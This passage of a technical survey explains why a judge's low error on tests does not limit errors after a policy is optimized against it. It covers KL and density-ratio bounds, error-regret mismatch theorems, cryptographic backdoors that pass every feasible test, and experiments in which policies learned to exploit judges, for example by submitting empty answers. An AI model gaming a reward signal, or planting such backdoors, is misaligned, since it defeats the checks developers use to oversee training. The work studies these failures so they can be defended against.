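The bound holds because e − ε equals the covariance, under D, between an output's density ratio and its membership in B. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, here √χ² and √(ε(1 − ε)). With ε = 0.1% and an average ratio of 10, the bound on e is 9.6%. If 10 were the maximum ratio instead, the bound would be 1%.

The third measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio over the optimized policy's outputs. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Many training methods penalize KL divergence directly, so it is often the number a developer has to hand. Liu and colleagues derive bounds of this kind by replacing each output with a single bit that records whether it lies in B. Discarding information cannot increase a divergence, so the KL divergence between two coins with biases e and ε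 is at most the divergence between the full distributions:

e·ln(e/ε) + (1 − e)·ln( (1 − e)/(1 − ε) ) ≤ KL.

A slightly weaker version is easier to use:

e ≤ ( KL + ln 2 ) / ln(1/ε).

With a divergence of 3 nats, an error rate of 0.1% can rise to about 53%. A policy reaches this rate if it makes every output in B about 530 times more likely and scales down the probabilities of all other outputs by one common factor.

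Moving all the probability onto B requires a density ratio of 1/ε throughout B, which gives a divergence of ln(1/ε) nats. That is 6.9 nats for ε = 0.1% and 27.6 nats for the judge that errs on one string in 10¹². Because the divergence is logarithmic in 1/ε, cutting a judge's error rate by a factor of a thousand adds only 6.9 nats to the divergence a policy needs to make the judge err every time.

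Two policies with the same KL divergence from the base policy can have very different worst cases. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, an expression that earlier papers had treated as its exact value. For n = 53, the bound is just under 3 nats. Best-of-53 can raise an error rate of 0.1% to at most 5.3%, because it makes no output more than 53 times as likely as it was under the base policy. A policy trained to the same divergence has no such limit on individual outputs, so its error rate could reach 53%. A developer who has measured only the KL divergence therefore can't assume that a trained policy is as safe as best-of-n with the same divergence.

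The Rényi divergences are a one-parameter family that interpolates between KL divergence and the logarithm of the maximum ratio. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) gives a short proof of the corresponding bound for the whole family, with e ≤ M·ε as the extreme case.

### Long texts

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so density ratios multiply too. If training makes each token of a 500-token solution 2% more likely, the whole solution becomes 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000, times more likely. With M = 20,000, the bound M·ε gives no information unless ε is below 0.005%.

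Some theory assumes bounded ratios. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) similarly consider this assumption unlikely to hold for a reasonable comparison policy when rewards are not simply right or wrong, because modern models write long texts. Huang and colleagues note that the maximum ratio can be exponentially large even when the average ratio is small.

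KL divergence adds up over tokens instead of multiplying, but it still grows with length. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token solution accumulates 5 nats, and an error rate of 0.1% could rise to about 80%.

If only a few texts have extreme ratios, the analyst can treat them separately. She picks a cut-off M, applies the factor M to the outputs below it, and counts all the outputs above it as errors:

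e ≤ M·ε + (probability, under the new policy, that the ratio exceeds M).

Sriraman and Block use essentially this probability as their definition of coverage. With ε = 0.1%, a cut-off of 50, and 2% of the new policy's outputs with ratios above it, the error rate is at most 7%. Liu and colleagues tighten the second term by counting only the part of each ratio above M. Anyone who has both policies and can compute each text's likelihood under them can easily estimate the probability. But after long training, most of a policy's outputs may have ratios above any useful cut-off.

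The density ratio can also be large without any new errors. Suppose training teaches the policy to open every solution with a greeting that it previously used once in 10,000 solutions. Some density ratios are now at least 10,000, and the KL divergence is at least 9.2 nats. If the algebra after the greeting is as good as before and the judge ignores greetings, the error rate hasn't changed. The ratios reflect every difference between the two policies' texts, and most of those differences may be unrelated to the judge's mistakes.

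### Where the errors sit in the score order

These are all upper bounds on the error rate. They depend on the size of B and the distance between two distributions, but not on the direction in which optimization moves the policy. Selection by score moves the policy toward the outputs the judge scores highest, so the actual error rate depends on what those outputs are.

Iyengar shows that when best-of-n uses scores that fall into a finite number of bins, the share of right answers among the winners converges to their share in the top occupied bin as n grows. Suppose 1% of all draws are wrong solutions in the top bin and another 1% are right solutions in the same bin. The error rate among the winners then approaches 50%, regardless of how well the judge separates right from wrong in the lower bins.

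Real judges vary widely in how often their highest-scoring answers are correct. Iyengar used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to test a score that combines the verdicts of many weaker judges. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring of 4 to 64 candidates was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that a judge had accepted. On GPQA, the highest-scoring candidate was correct only about 43% of the time, worse than the result from a single call to a judge (46% to 49%).

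Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *ROC-N-Reroll* that accuracy at high compute is in general impossible to predict from accuracy at low compute, both for best-of-n and for resampling until a score clears a threshold. Suppose one draw in 10,000 is a wrong solution that outscores everything else. Best-of-16 selects such a solution 0.16% of the time, too rarely to show up in most experiments, while best-of-10,000 selects one 63% of the time.

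## Why low error on the test distribution does not bound the loss of an optimized policy

Unlike best-of-n selection, training against a judge can produce a policy that writes almost nothing except what the judge scores highest. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study this outcome in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, where the judge is a reward model, which gives each output a numerical score. They ask when a low average error on D guarantees that the best policy by the judge's scores is also good by the true scores. They call a failure of this guarantee an error-regret mismatch.

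### Safe and unsafe test distributions

In reinforcement learning, a policy observes a state and picks an action. In the tutoring service, the state is a problem and the action is a complete solution. The theorems also cover tasks with many steps, where a discount rate γ makes later rewards count for less. The true reward function R assigns each state-action pair its correct reward, and the judge R̂ estimates R.

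Regret is the share of the attainable value that a policy loses:

regret(π) = ( best value − value of π ) / ( best value − worst value ).

Value here means expected true reward, and the best and worst values are taken over all policies. If a right solution has true reward 1 and a wrong one 0, and every problem has solutions of both kinds, regret is the share of problems the policy gets wrong.

Lukas Fluri, the paper's first author, sets out the formal statements in a summary on the forum LessWrong. Fix an error limit ε and a regret limit L. The distribution D is safe if the regret is below L for every judge and every policy that meet two conditions:

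1. The judge's average absolute error under D, divided by the range of the true rewards, is at most ε.
2. The policy is optimal according to the judge.

One judge that breaks the rule is enough to make D unsafe.

We can work out the safe distributions by hand for a single problem with one right answer and several wrong ones. A wrong answer ties for the judge's highest score if its score rises from 0 to 1, which adds that answer's probability to the average error, or if the right answer's score falls to 0, which adds the right answer's probability. Mixing the two changes never adds less error than the smaller of them. So D is safe exactly when it gives every possible answer a probability above ε. Fluri and colleagues prove that the safe distributions always form a set of this kind, defined by linear inequalities. Writing down the inequalities requires the true reward function, so they can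 do it only for toy problems.

Their positive result covers any D that gives every state-action pair some probability. For every regret limit L above zero, there is then an ε small enough to make D safe. The reason is that a tiny average error forces the judge to be nearly right on each pair, including the rare ones. It is sufficient that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of values / range of rewards) · (smallest probability under D) · L.

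The factors before the smallest probability come to at most 1/√2. With a million equally likely pairs and a regret limit of 0.1, the error must therefore be below about 7 × 10⁻⁸, even in the most favourable case.

This bound is tight up to a factor of √2. Suppose a problem has a million equally likely solutions, worth between 0 and 1, and one of them is worth 0.1 less than the best. A judge that overrates only this solution, by 0.1, has an average error of one ten-millionth. A policy that always picks this solution is optimal by the judge's scores but has a regret of 0.1.

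By the rule of three, certifying an error rate of 7 in 100 million takes about 42 million examples without a mistake, or 42 for every pair, by which point the developer has checked practically the whole space. She cannot do this with text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²³⁴⁹ different solutions of 500 tokens, and the least likely of them has a probability of at most about 10⁻²³⁴⁹. If the policy's sampling method never produces certain texts, the smallest probability is zero and the positive result doesn't apply.

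### A judge that is wrong only on a rare set

In practice a developer has a fixed error limit ε, such as the 0.1% that 3,000 clean tests support. Fluri and colleagues show that, for such a limit, D is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least L and the pairs it ever visits have a total probability below ε under D.

The proof constructs a judge that scores every pair correctly except the ones the bad policy visits, which it gives the highest possible reward or slightly more. The judge's average error is then about the probability of that set, which is below ε. The bad policy receives the top score at every step, so it is optimal under the judge's scores.

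For the tutoring service, suppose that wrong solutions in Roman numerals make up 0.01% of D, and that the policy could write one for every problem. The judge gives these solutions a score of 1.01 and scores everything else correctly. Its average error is about 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, and a test on 3,000 held-out solutions would find no mistakes 74% of the time. The policy that maximizes the judge's scores answers every problem wrongly in Roman numerals and has a regret of 1. Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model has almost never seen harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space.

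Free text easily meets the condition. Each problem needs only one wrong solution whose probability under D, given that problem, is below 0.1%, and almost any specific long wrong solution has a probability that low.

Collecting better data doesn't solve this while ε stays fixed. According to a corollary, every distribution is unsafe if there are at least 1/ε policies with regret of at least L, no two of which ever visit the same pair. The probabilities of the sets they visit add up to at most 1, so at least one set has a probability of no more than ε. For ε = 0.1%, a thousand different wrong solutions to each problem are enough, because the first policy can always give the first wrong solution, the second policy the second, and so on. Even a test set deliberately filled with wrong solutions would cover at least one of these policies poorly.

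The positive and negative results are consistent because the first fixes D and the second fixes ε. For any fixed D that covers everything, a small enough error ε on D bounds the optimized policy's loss. But if ε is fixed first and there are enough separate ways to be wrong, no choice of D guarantees such a bound.

### Penalties and human feedback

Developers usually maximize a judge's score minus a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from a reference policy. Fluri and colleagues show that modified versions of both results hold with this penalty.

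If D covers every pair and the reference policy is not already optimal for the true reward minus the penalty, a small enough ε guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy. However, if a deterministic policy has a regret of 1, D is unsafe when it gives the pairs that policy visits a total probability of at most ε/(1 + C), where C is a finite constant that depends on the task, the regret limit and the penalty. These pairs have to be rarer than in the case without a penalty, because the judge must overrate them by enough to outweigh the penalty.

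A separate theorem covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training chatbots. In RLHF, people choose between pairs of the reference policy's answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Training then maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty. The theorem has two conditions:

1. The reference policy gives every answer a positive probability.
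2. For each prompt, there is an answer with a true reward below (1 − L)·(best reward) + L·(worst reward), and the reference policy produces it sufficiently rarely.

When the reward-threshold and rarity conditions both hold, for any mix of prompts, some reward model predicts the human choices to within ε but leads to a penalized policy with regret of at least L. If correct solutions have reward 1 and incorrect ones have reward 0, every incorrect solution falls below the reward threshold for any L under 1. Fluri and colleagues expect the rarity condition to hold for language models too, because these models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

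*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple example. The reference policy gives a good answer with probability 1 − q and otherwise one of K bad answers. The good answer has a true reward of 0 and the bad ones −1. The judge scores the good answer correctly but gives the bad ones a positive score. KL-penalized training, carried to its optimum, multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β·score) and rescales, where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the judge scores bad answers at +1 and q is 0.1%, its mean squared error under the reference policy is only 0.004, but bad answers make up about half of the trained policy's output at β = 7 and 96% at β = 10.

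### Would training produce such a judge?

All these theorems prove that a bad judge exists among those with low error, but not how often training produces one. Lukas Fluri acknowledges that the definition of safety ignores how likely each judge is, and he expects deep learning to do better than the worst case, as it does elsewhere. He calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. He also presents the RLHF theorem as a reply to the worry that particular algorithms might avoid the problem. The reply is only partial, because the theorem accounts for the loss and penalty that RLHF uses but still covers every reward model with a low loss.

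*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with four possible answers and a linear reward fitted by maximum likelihood, the usual method. The policy that maximizes the fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 at every sample size n above one. The fitted reward still converges to the true one if the error is weighted by how well the data cover each comparison, so this is a small example of error-regret mismatch. A pessimistic version of the method, which lowers the reward of poorly covered answers, produces a policy whose loss shrinks as 1/√n. The example shows that ordinary fitting can fail in this way, but a linear reward over four answers is weak evidence about large networks.

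Fluri and colleagues start with a given true reward and look for a bad judge, whereas *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts with any learning procedure and constructs a true reward on which it fails. In this construction, each prompt has two answers, and the reference policy gives the second with probability 1/C. For a large group of prompts, independent coin flips decide whether the second answer is slightly better or slightly worse than the first. The group is too large for the data to reliably reveal the flips, so the learner often has to guess.

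For some set of flips, the expected loss is then at least √(Cε)/(4√2), where ε is now the smallest average squared error that any function in the learner's class achieves. With C = 100 and a root-mean-square error of 1% of the reward scale, every learner loses at least 1.8% of that scale for some true reward. The errors that cause this loss are each about 14% of the scale, but they affect only 0.5% of the sampled answers.

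Learning may still work for tasks such as judging algebra, where correctness has a pattern to learn, unlike coin flips. But the result means that a reply based on good training methods also needs an assumption about the task.

An assumption about generalization would have to turn a bound on the average error into a bound on individual errors, at least for outputs with high scores. Suppose that whenever the judge errs by an amount h on one output, it also errs by at least h/2 on a set of outputs with probability m under D. Every serious error is then accompanied by errors on ordinary outputs, where a test can find them. The average error is at least mh/2, so no single error can exceed 2ε/m. With ε = 0.1% and m = 5%, every score is within 4 percentage points of the truth. The policy that maximizes the judge's score then loses at most 8 points, 4 because the judge overrates the policy's choice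 and 4 because it underrates the best output. A one-sided assumption would also be enough. If the judge only underrates rare outputs, as the pessimistic estimator is designed to do, there are no inflated scores for optimization to exploit.

Evidence suggests that we can't generally assume a judge has no isolated errors. Classifiers have adversarial examples, which are slightly altered versions of correctly classified inputs that the classifier gets wrong. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes them as a widespread, generic phenomenon. A judge with such errors can be right about almost all inputs drawn from D and wrong about an input very close to one of them.

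Once someone has seen an error, correcting it can generalize well to other outputs, but the theory of Dandapanthula and colleagues assumes that a label corrects the judge's score only for the labelled output. Under this assumption, correcting the scores of K bad answers takes on the order of K·log K labels with the best possible sampling scheme, and about 1/q times as many if the labelled outputs come from the reference policy.

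Their experiment with clinical notes needed far fewer. A language-model judge scored notes for completeness and overrated those with invented vital signs, which the base policy rarely wrote. A second model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When the eight came from the base policy, training against the revised judge raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from a distribution weighted towards outputs that optimization might favour, the share fell to 1.0%. Another language model supplied the labels because physicians were not available to label thousands of notes. Eight examples were enough to correct this kind of error, but only when the sample covered the kind of notes the judge overrated.

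The theorems also assume that the policy reaches the exact optimum. A real training run stops earlier and can only reinforce outputs that it samples. This gives limited protection, because training usually draws many more samples than testing. A test with 3,000 examples will contain 0.3 wrong solutions in Roman numerals on average. A training run that samples a million solutions will initially produce them at a rate of 100 per million, and each one receives the top score. Only much rarer errors, such as the single accepted string in 10¹², are likely to remain unsampled in a run of that size, and only if the scores of other outputs do not lead the policy toward them.

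### Backdoors that testing cannot find

The Roman-numeral judge would fail a large enough test on D. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some flawed judges pass every computationally feasible test. Their theorems concern a trainer who hides the errors on purpose. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier with a hidden backdoor and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get an application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

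The first construction uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check a signature but not produce one. The trainer takes any classifier and adds a check that treats part of each input as a message and the rest as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns the verdict the trainer chose. Otherwise it works as before.

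The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under this standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers disagree.

Held-out testing is efficient and doesn't use the secret key. If it had a real chance of finding an input on which the original and altered judges disagree, it could also be used to forge signatures, which is assumed to be infeasible. The altered judge must therefore have almost exactly the same held-out error as the original. Drawing larger samples or choosing inputs cleverly doesn't help a tester with realistic computing power.

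A second construction cannot be detected even by inspecting the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and fixed. The trainer runs the normal algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the result from a normally trained network, even with access to all the weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of network, so it remains an open question whether anyone could do the same to a large language model.

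A judge with the signature backdoor would accept any wrong solution that carried a valid signature, so a policy with the key could bring the judge's on-policy error to 100%. An ordinary policy in training has no key, and retrying, best-of-n and training against the judge's verdicts are all efficient procedures, so the theorem implies that they would almost never trigger the backdoor.

A good objection is that honest training need not produce such a backdoor. A network that learns from teachers' verdicts seems unlikely to assemble a signature scheme by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from natural adversarial examples, which need no key and typically require larger changes to the input.

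A developer who uses somebody else's judge can't rely on this reply, because she can't tell by testing whether the judge was trained honestly. She could ask the trainer for a proof that it ran the agreed algorithm with properly random numbers. Producing such a proof takes the trainer considerably more computation than the training itself, and it doesn't protect her if she also relies on the trainer to design the method. Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into a similar-sized one that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

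A developer who trained the judge herself can ignore planted backdoors, but she still has to account for the judge's natural errors. Triggering these errors doesn't require a secret key, so a policy can find them just by optimizing for higher scores.

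## What happens when policies are trained against judges of known accuracy

The worst-case theorems don't show how often training against a judge with a low error rate produces a bad policy. To study this, experimenters measure a judge's errors on a fixed sample, train a policy against the judge, and score the policy's outputs with a more accurate reference that isn't used in training. If the judge's scores keep rising while the reference scores stall or fall, the policy is probably exploiting the judge's errors.

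### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used an early version of this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings of every output would have cost too much, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs written by a policy. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these choices and used them as the judges. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each judge, either by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's scores for its outputs.

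The gold score first rose and later fell, while the judge's own score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, and R the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the judge. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The curve for reinforcement learning returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

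Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although this result may depend on the training settings.

The gold score fell, so the judges' errors must have had some structure that optimization could exploit. Independent, normally distributed noise added to the true score would not have caused the fall. If such noise varied as much as true quality, half of every gain in the judge's score would be real, on average. More noise would make the real share smaller, but true quality would never fall as the judge's score rose.

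Gao and colleagues also asked whether judges with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimization, regardless of whether a larger model or more data produced that loss. Using best-of-1,000 selection, they found weak evidence for this. If it held in general, developers could choose between judges with an ordinary held-out test. But these judges shared an architecture and a source of labels, and judges built in different ways are harder to compare.

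### A more accurate judge that failed in training

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared judges that check whether a policy's final answer to a mathematics problem matches a known answer. Most developers use a hand-written program for this. The answers it accepts are almost always correct, but it rejects about 14% of correct answers because they are written in an unexpected form. Huang and colleagues therefore had a language model recheck every answer the program rejected.

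They tested several such models on rejected answers from a strong reasoning model, treating GPT-4o's verdicts as correct. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. They also probed each judge with wrong answers designed to fool it. The probe column gives the highest success rate among six kinds of attack. Finally, they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against some of the judges and had GPT-4o score its answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint.

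| Judge | Precision | Recall | Most successful probe | Judge's reward compared with GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 25.5% | Stayed close |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% | Diverged after about 450 iterations |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.1% | Stayed within 0.004 |

Fine-tuning improved the judge on average in the static test. On the problems used to train the policy, however, only recall rose, and precision barely changed (0.69 against 0.70). During training, the fine-tuned judge's reward surged around iteration 450, and GPT-4o's reward later dropped steeply. The policy had learned to submit answers with no mathematical content. Its best checkpoint scored 55.6 on a set of mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3 for the policy trained with the base model and 55.0 for the one trained with the program alone.

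The static test used genuine attempts by a capable model, so it was unlikely to reveal how the judge would treat empty answers. The designed probes revealed this weakness but did not predict which judge would fail. The base model accepted meaningless text about twice as often as the fine-tuned one (20.8% against 10.6%), yet only the fine-tuned judge failed during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the base model, but the same policy did exploit the fine-tuned one, so chance may also have played a part.

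The xVerify judge is discriminative and outputs a verdict directly, while the other two are generative and write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer this reasoning, whereas a direct verdict leaves less to manipulate. The 3B xVerify model was also larger and more accurate than the judge that failed, so the training runs alone do not isolate the effect of its design. The probes give better evidence. A smaller xVerify model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the same recall as the fine-tuned judge and slightly higher precision, but no kind of probe in the table's set fooled it more than 0.4% of the time.

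### Errors among newly earned credits

Many tasks have no single right answer. In medicine, for example, developers may give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question, and reward the policy for the criteria its answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies this way on medical and science questions. Their judges were two OpenAI models, the small GPT-4o-mini and the more capable GPT-OSS-120B. They used a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as the reference.

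Before training, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts with the majority vote of a three-member panel on answers from the untrained 7-billion-parameter policy. During training, they examined the criteria that the judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one, 25 iterations earlier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject.

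| Judge and subject | Wrongly credited, share of all criteria before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The two percentages in a row have different denominators, so GPT-4o-mini's errors on medical criteria did not grow from 10.3% to 65%. The first figure is the share of all criteria that it wrongly credits, and the second is the share of its new credits that the panel rejects. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 criteria, the panel finds 400 met and 600 unmet. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credits 103 of the unmet criteria and, at its measured rate, wrongly denies 68 of the met ones, so it credits 435 in total. The 103 errors are 10.3% of all criteria,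 17% of the unmet ones and 24% of the credits. If the judge grants 60 new credits between two checkpoints and the panel rejects 39 of them, the exploitation rate is 65%, although those 39 errors are only 3.9% of all criteria.

The rise from 39% to 65% is a fair comparison, but the rate can rise without any increase in the number of wrong credits, because real improvements may become rarer as training goes on. In the reward curves for GPT-4o-mini, however, the judge's reward rose sharply while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off, so the policy was still collecting credits that brought little real improvement.

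Across all four runs, the weaker judge produced about seven times as many wrong new credits as the stronger one. Its static rate of wrong credits was only about two to four times as high, so the static test ranked the judges correctly but understated how much they differed during policy training.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to classify 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit. In 36% of them, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some, and in 35% it treated something unstated as stated. In most of the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. This mix barely changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges. These policies mostly produced more of the mistakes the judges were already making, unlike the policy that learned to submit empty answers.

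An external test, HealthBench, supports the panel's account of the medical runs. It consists of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini reached its highest score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain to the end. However, GPT-4.1 graded the responses, so this test also relied on a learned judge.

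Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that can be computed without a panel. The policy answers with the rubric shown, and they measure how much less likely it finds the same answers when the rubric is hidden. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping when the gap was smallest gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below the best for policies of three sizes, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the judge's highest reward.

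A better judge did not correct a poor rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% when it did not. The trained policy covered more points, but its answers were longer and less accurate. Measuring how often the judge misapplies criteria cannot reveal this problem, because the judge may apply every criterion correctly.

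### False accepts that a policy can reach

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of judges with errors and concluded that the rate of false accepts matters less than whether the policy can find and repeat them. To see why, suppose a judge errs at random, accepting wrong answers with probability f and rejecting right ones with probability g, whatever the answers contain. A right answer earns 1 − f − g more than a wrong one, on average. Training typically compares several answers to the same problem, so if this difference is positive, training still pushes the policy towards right answers, but more slowly.

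Policies can therefore tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. But tolerance varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, where the formula predicts at most slower learning.

False accepts that depend on the content of an answer can be much more harmful. Egashira and colleagues, also covered in the review, trained policies on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen trigger, such as a particular word. With a checker that had no trigger, the policy's first attempt was right 85.6% of the time. One trigger reduced this to 0.6% and another to 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

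The damage followed how often the policy's initial outputs contained the trigger, multiplied by how much extra reward the trigger brought. Both matter because, in an idealized update that raises each output's probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, the share of outputs with the trigger grows at a rate proportional to that share times the extra reward. A rare trigger therefore spreads slowly at first, and a trigger that the policy never samples doesn't spread.

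Several null results in Gupta and Joshi's review fit this account. Zhang trained a policy with incomplete unit tests, which inflated its training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on held-out tests almost unchanged. Wrong programs that passed the incomplete tests did not become more common over 800 steps. Wang and colleagues gave judges eight artificial biases. Policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Chance also affects the outcome. Li, Wu and Liu trained against the same judge with ten random seeds, and the policy collapsed in five of the runs.

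A judge's static accuracy is still somewhat useful as a rough filter. In a study by Yan and colleagues, a policy got worse when trained against judges with at most 81% accuracy and improved when trained against judges with at least 92% accuracy.

The clearest test of reachability, in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), uses a program instead of a learned reference to compute the true reward exactly. In the test, access rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and the policy must explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can find every smallest set of features that settles the decision. The true reward is high when an explanation cites all the features in such a set and few irrelevant ones.

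Arunkumar and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter policies against deliberately degraded judges. Before training, they tested the judges on constructed explanations, some faithful, some incomplete and some padded with extra features. A judge's selection error is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. The policy started with a true reward of 0.73. Where the table gives two final rewards, they come from two random seeds.

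| What the judge rewards | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact true reward | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Citing the relevant features, with no penalty for extras | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| The true reward, with 15% of citations misread | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Only stating the right decision | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Citations as read by a language model | 0.09 | 0.87 |

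The judge that rewards citing enough features is easy to exploit, because an explanation that cites nearly every feature always passes. In one run, the policy came to cite between seven and eight features on average. The judge scored the policy's final explanations at 0.940 on held-out cases, while their true reward was 0.667.

The judge that only checks the decision had the highest selection error, no better than chance, but did less damage in this experiment. Almost from the start, every explanation stated the right decision and earned full marks, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. This safeguard is not dependable, because when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, one run with this judge lost as much true reward as a run with the padding flaw.

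The misread citations also show that a judge's errors can do harm even when the policy cannot exploit them. The misreadings were random, yet the true reward still fell below its starting point. Misreading 15% of the features corrupts about 80% of explanations, so little useful signal remained. After accounting for selection error and for steps without any signal, Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that judges with inflated scores did 2.3 times as much damage as those with deflated scores (interval 1.7 to 7.3). A judge using an outdated rule list understated the true reward by more than 0.3 but did no measurable harm, because it still ranked explanations almost correctly.

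Repeat runs reproduced the direction of these results but not their size. In all ten runs with the padding flaw, the final true reward was lower than in the matching run with the exact reward, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. But the loss in true reward ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and five planned tests did not explain why it was smaller. The weakest starting model showed no clear loss (0.017). After longer preparatory training raised that model's initial reward from 0.672 to 0.764, its loss from the same flaw was 0.087, which suggests that a policy needs some competence before it can exploit a judge.

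### Small policies and fallible references

That result makes it risky to generalize from small policies. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics and rarely with more than 32 billion parameters. Frontier models may find false accepts that these policies could not. False accepts may also add less to their reward, since they can earn more reward from correct answers.

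The few comparisons across policy sizes show no clear trend. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Neither result is strong evidence about policies many times larger.

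Relying on Qwen causes a separate problem. Shao and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi discuss, raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with correct ones. One explanation is that the model had already seen much of the benchmark. Rising test scores for such a model are therefore weak evidence that its judge gave useful rewards.

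Most of these experiments also use learned judges as references. Training never uses the reference's scores, so the policy gets no direct reward for fooling it, but an output that fools the judge may fool the reference too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), another study in the review, reports that training against judges that reason before answering taught policies to produce outputs that also misled the gold judge, with a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. Close agreement between a judge and its reference therefore doesn't prove that the policy's outputs aren't misleading both.

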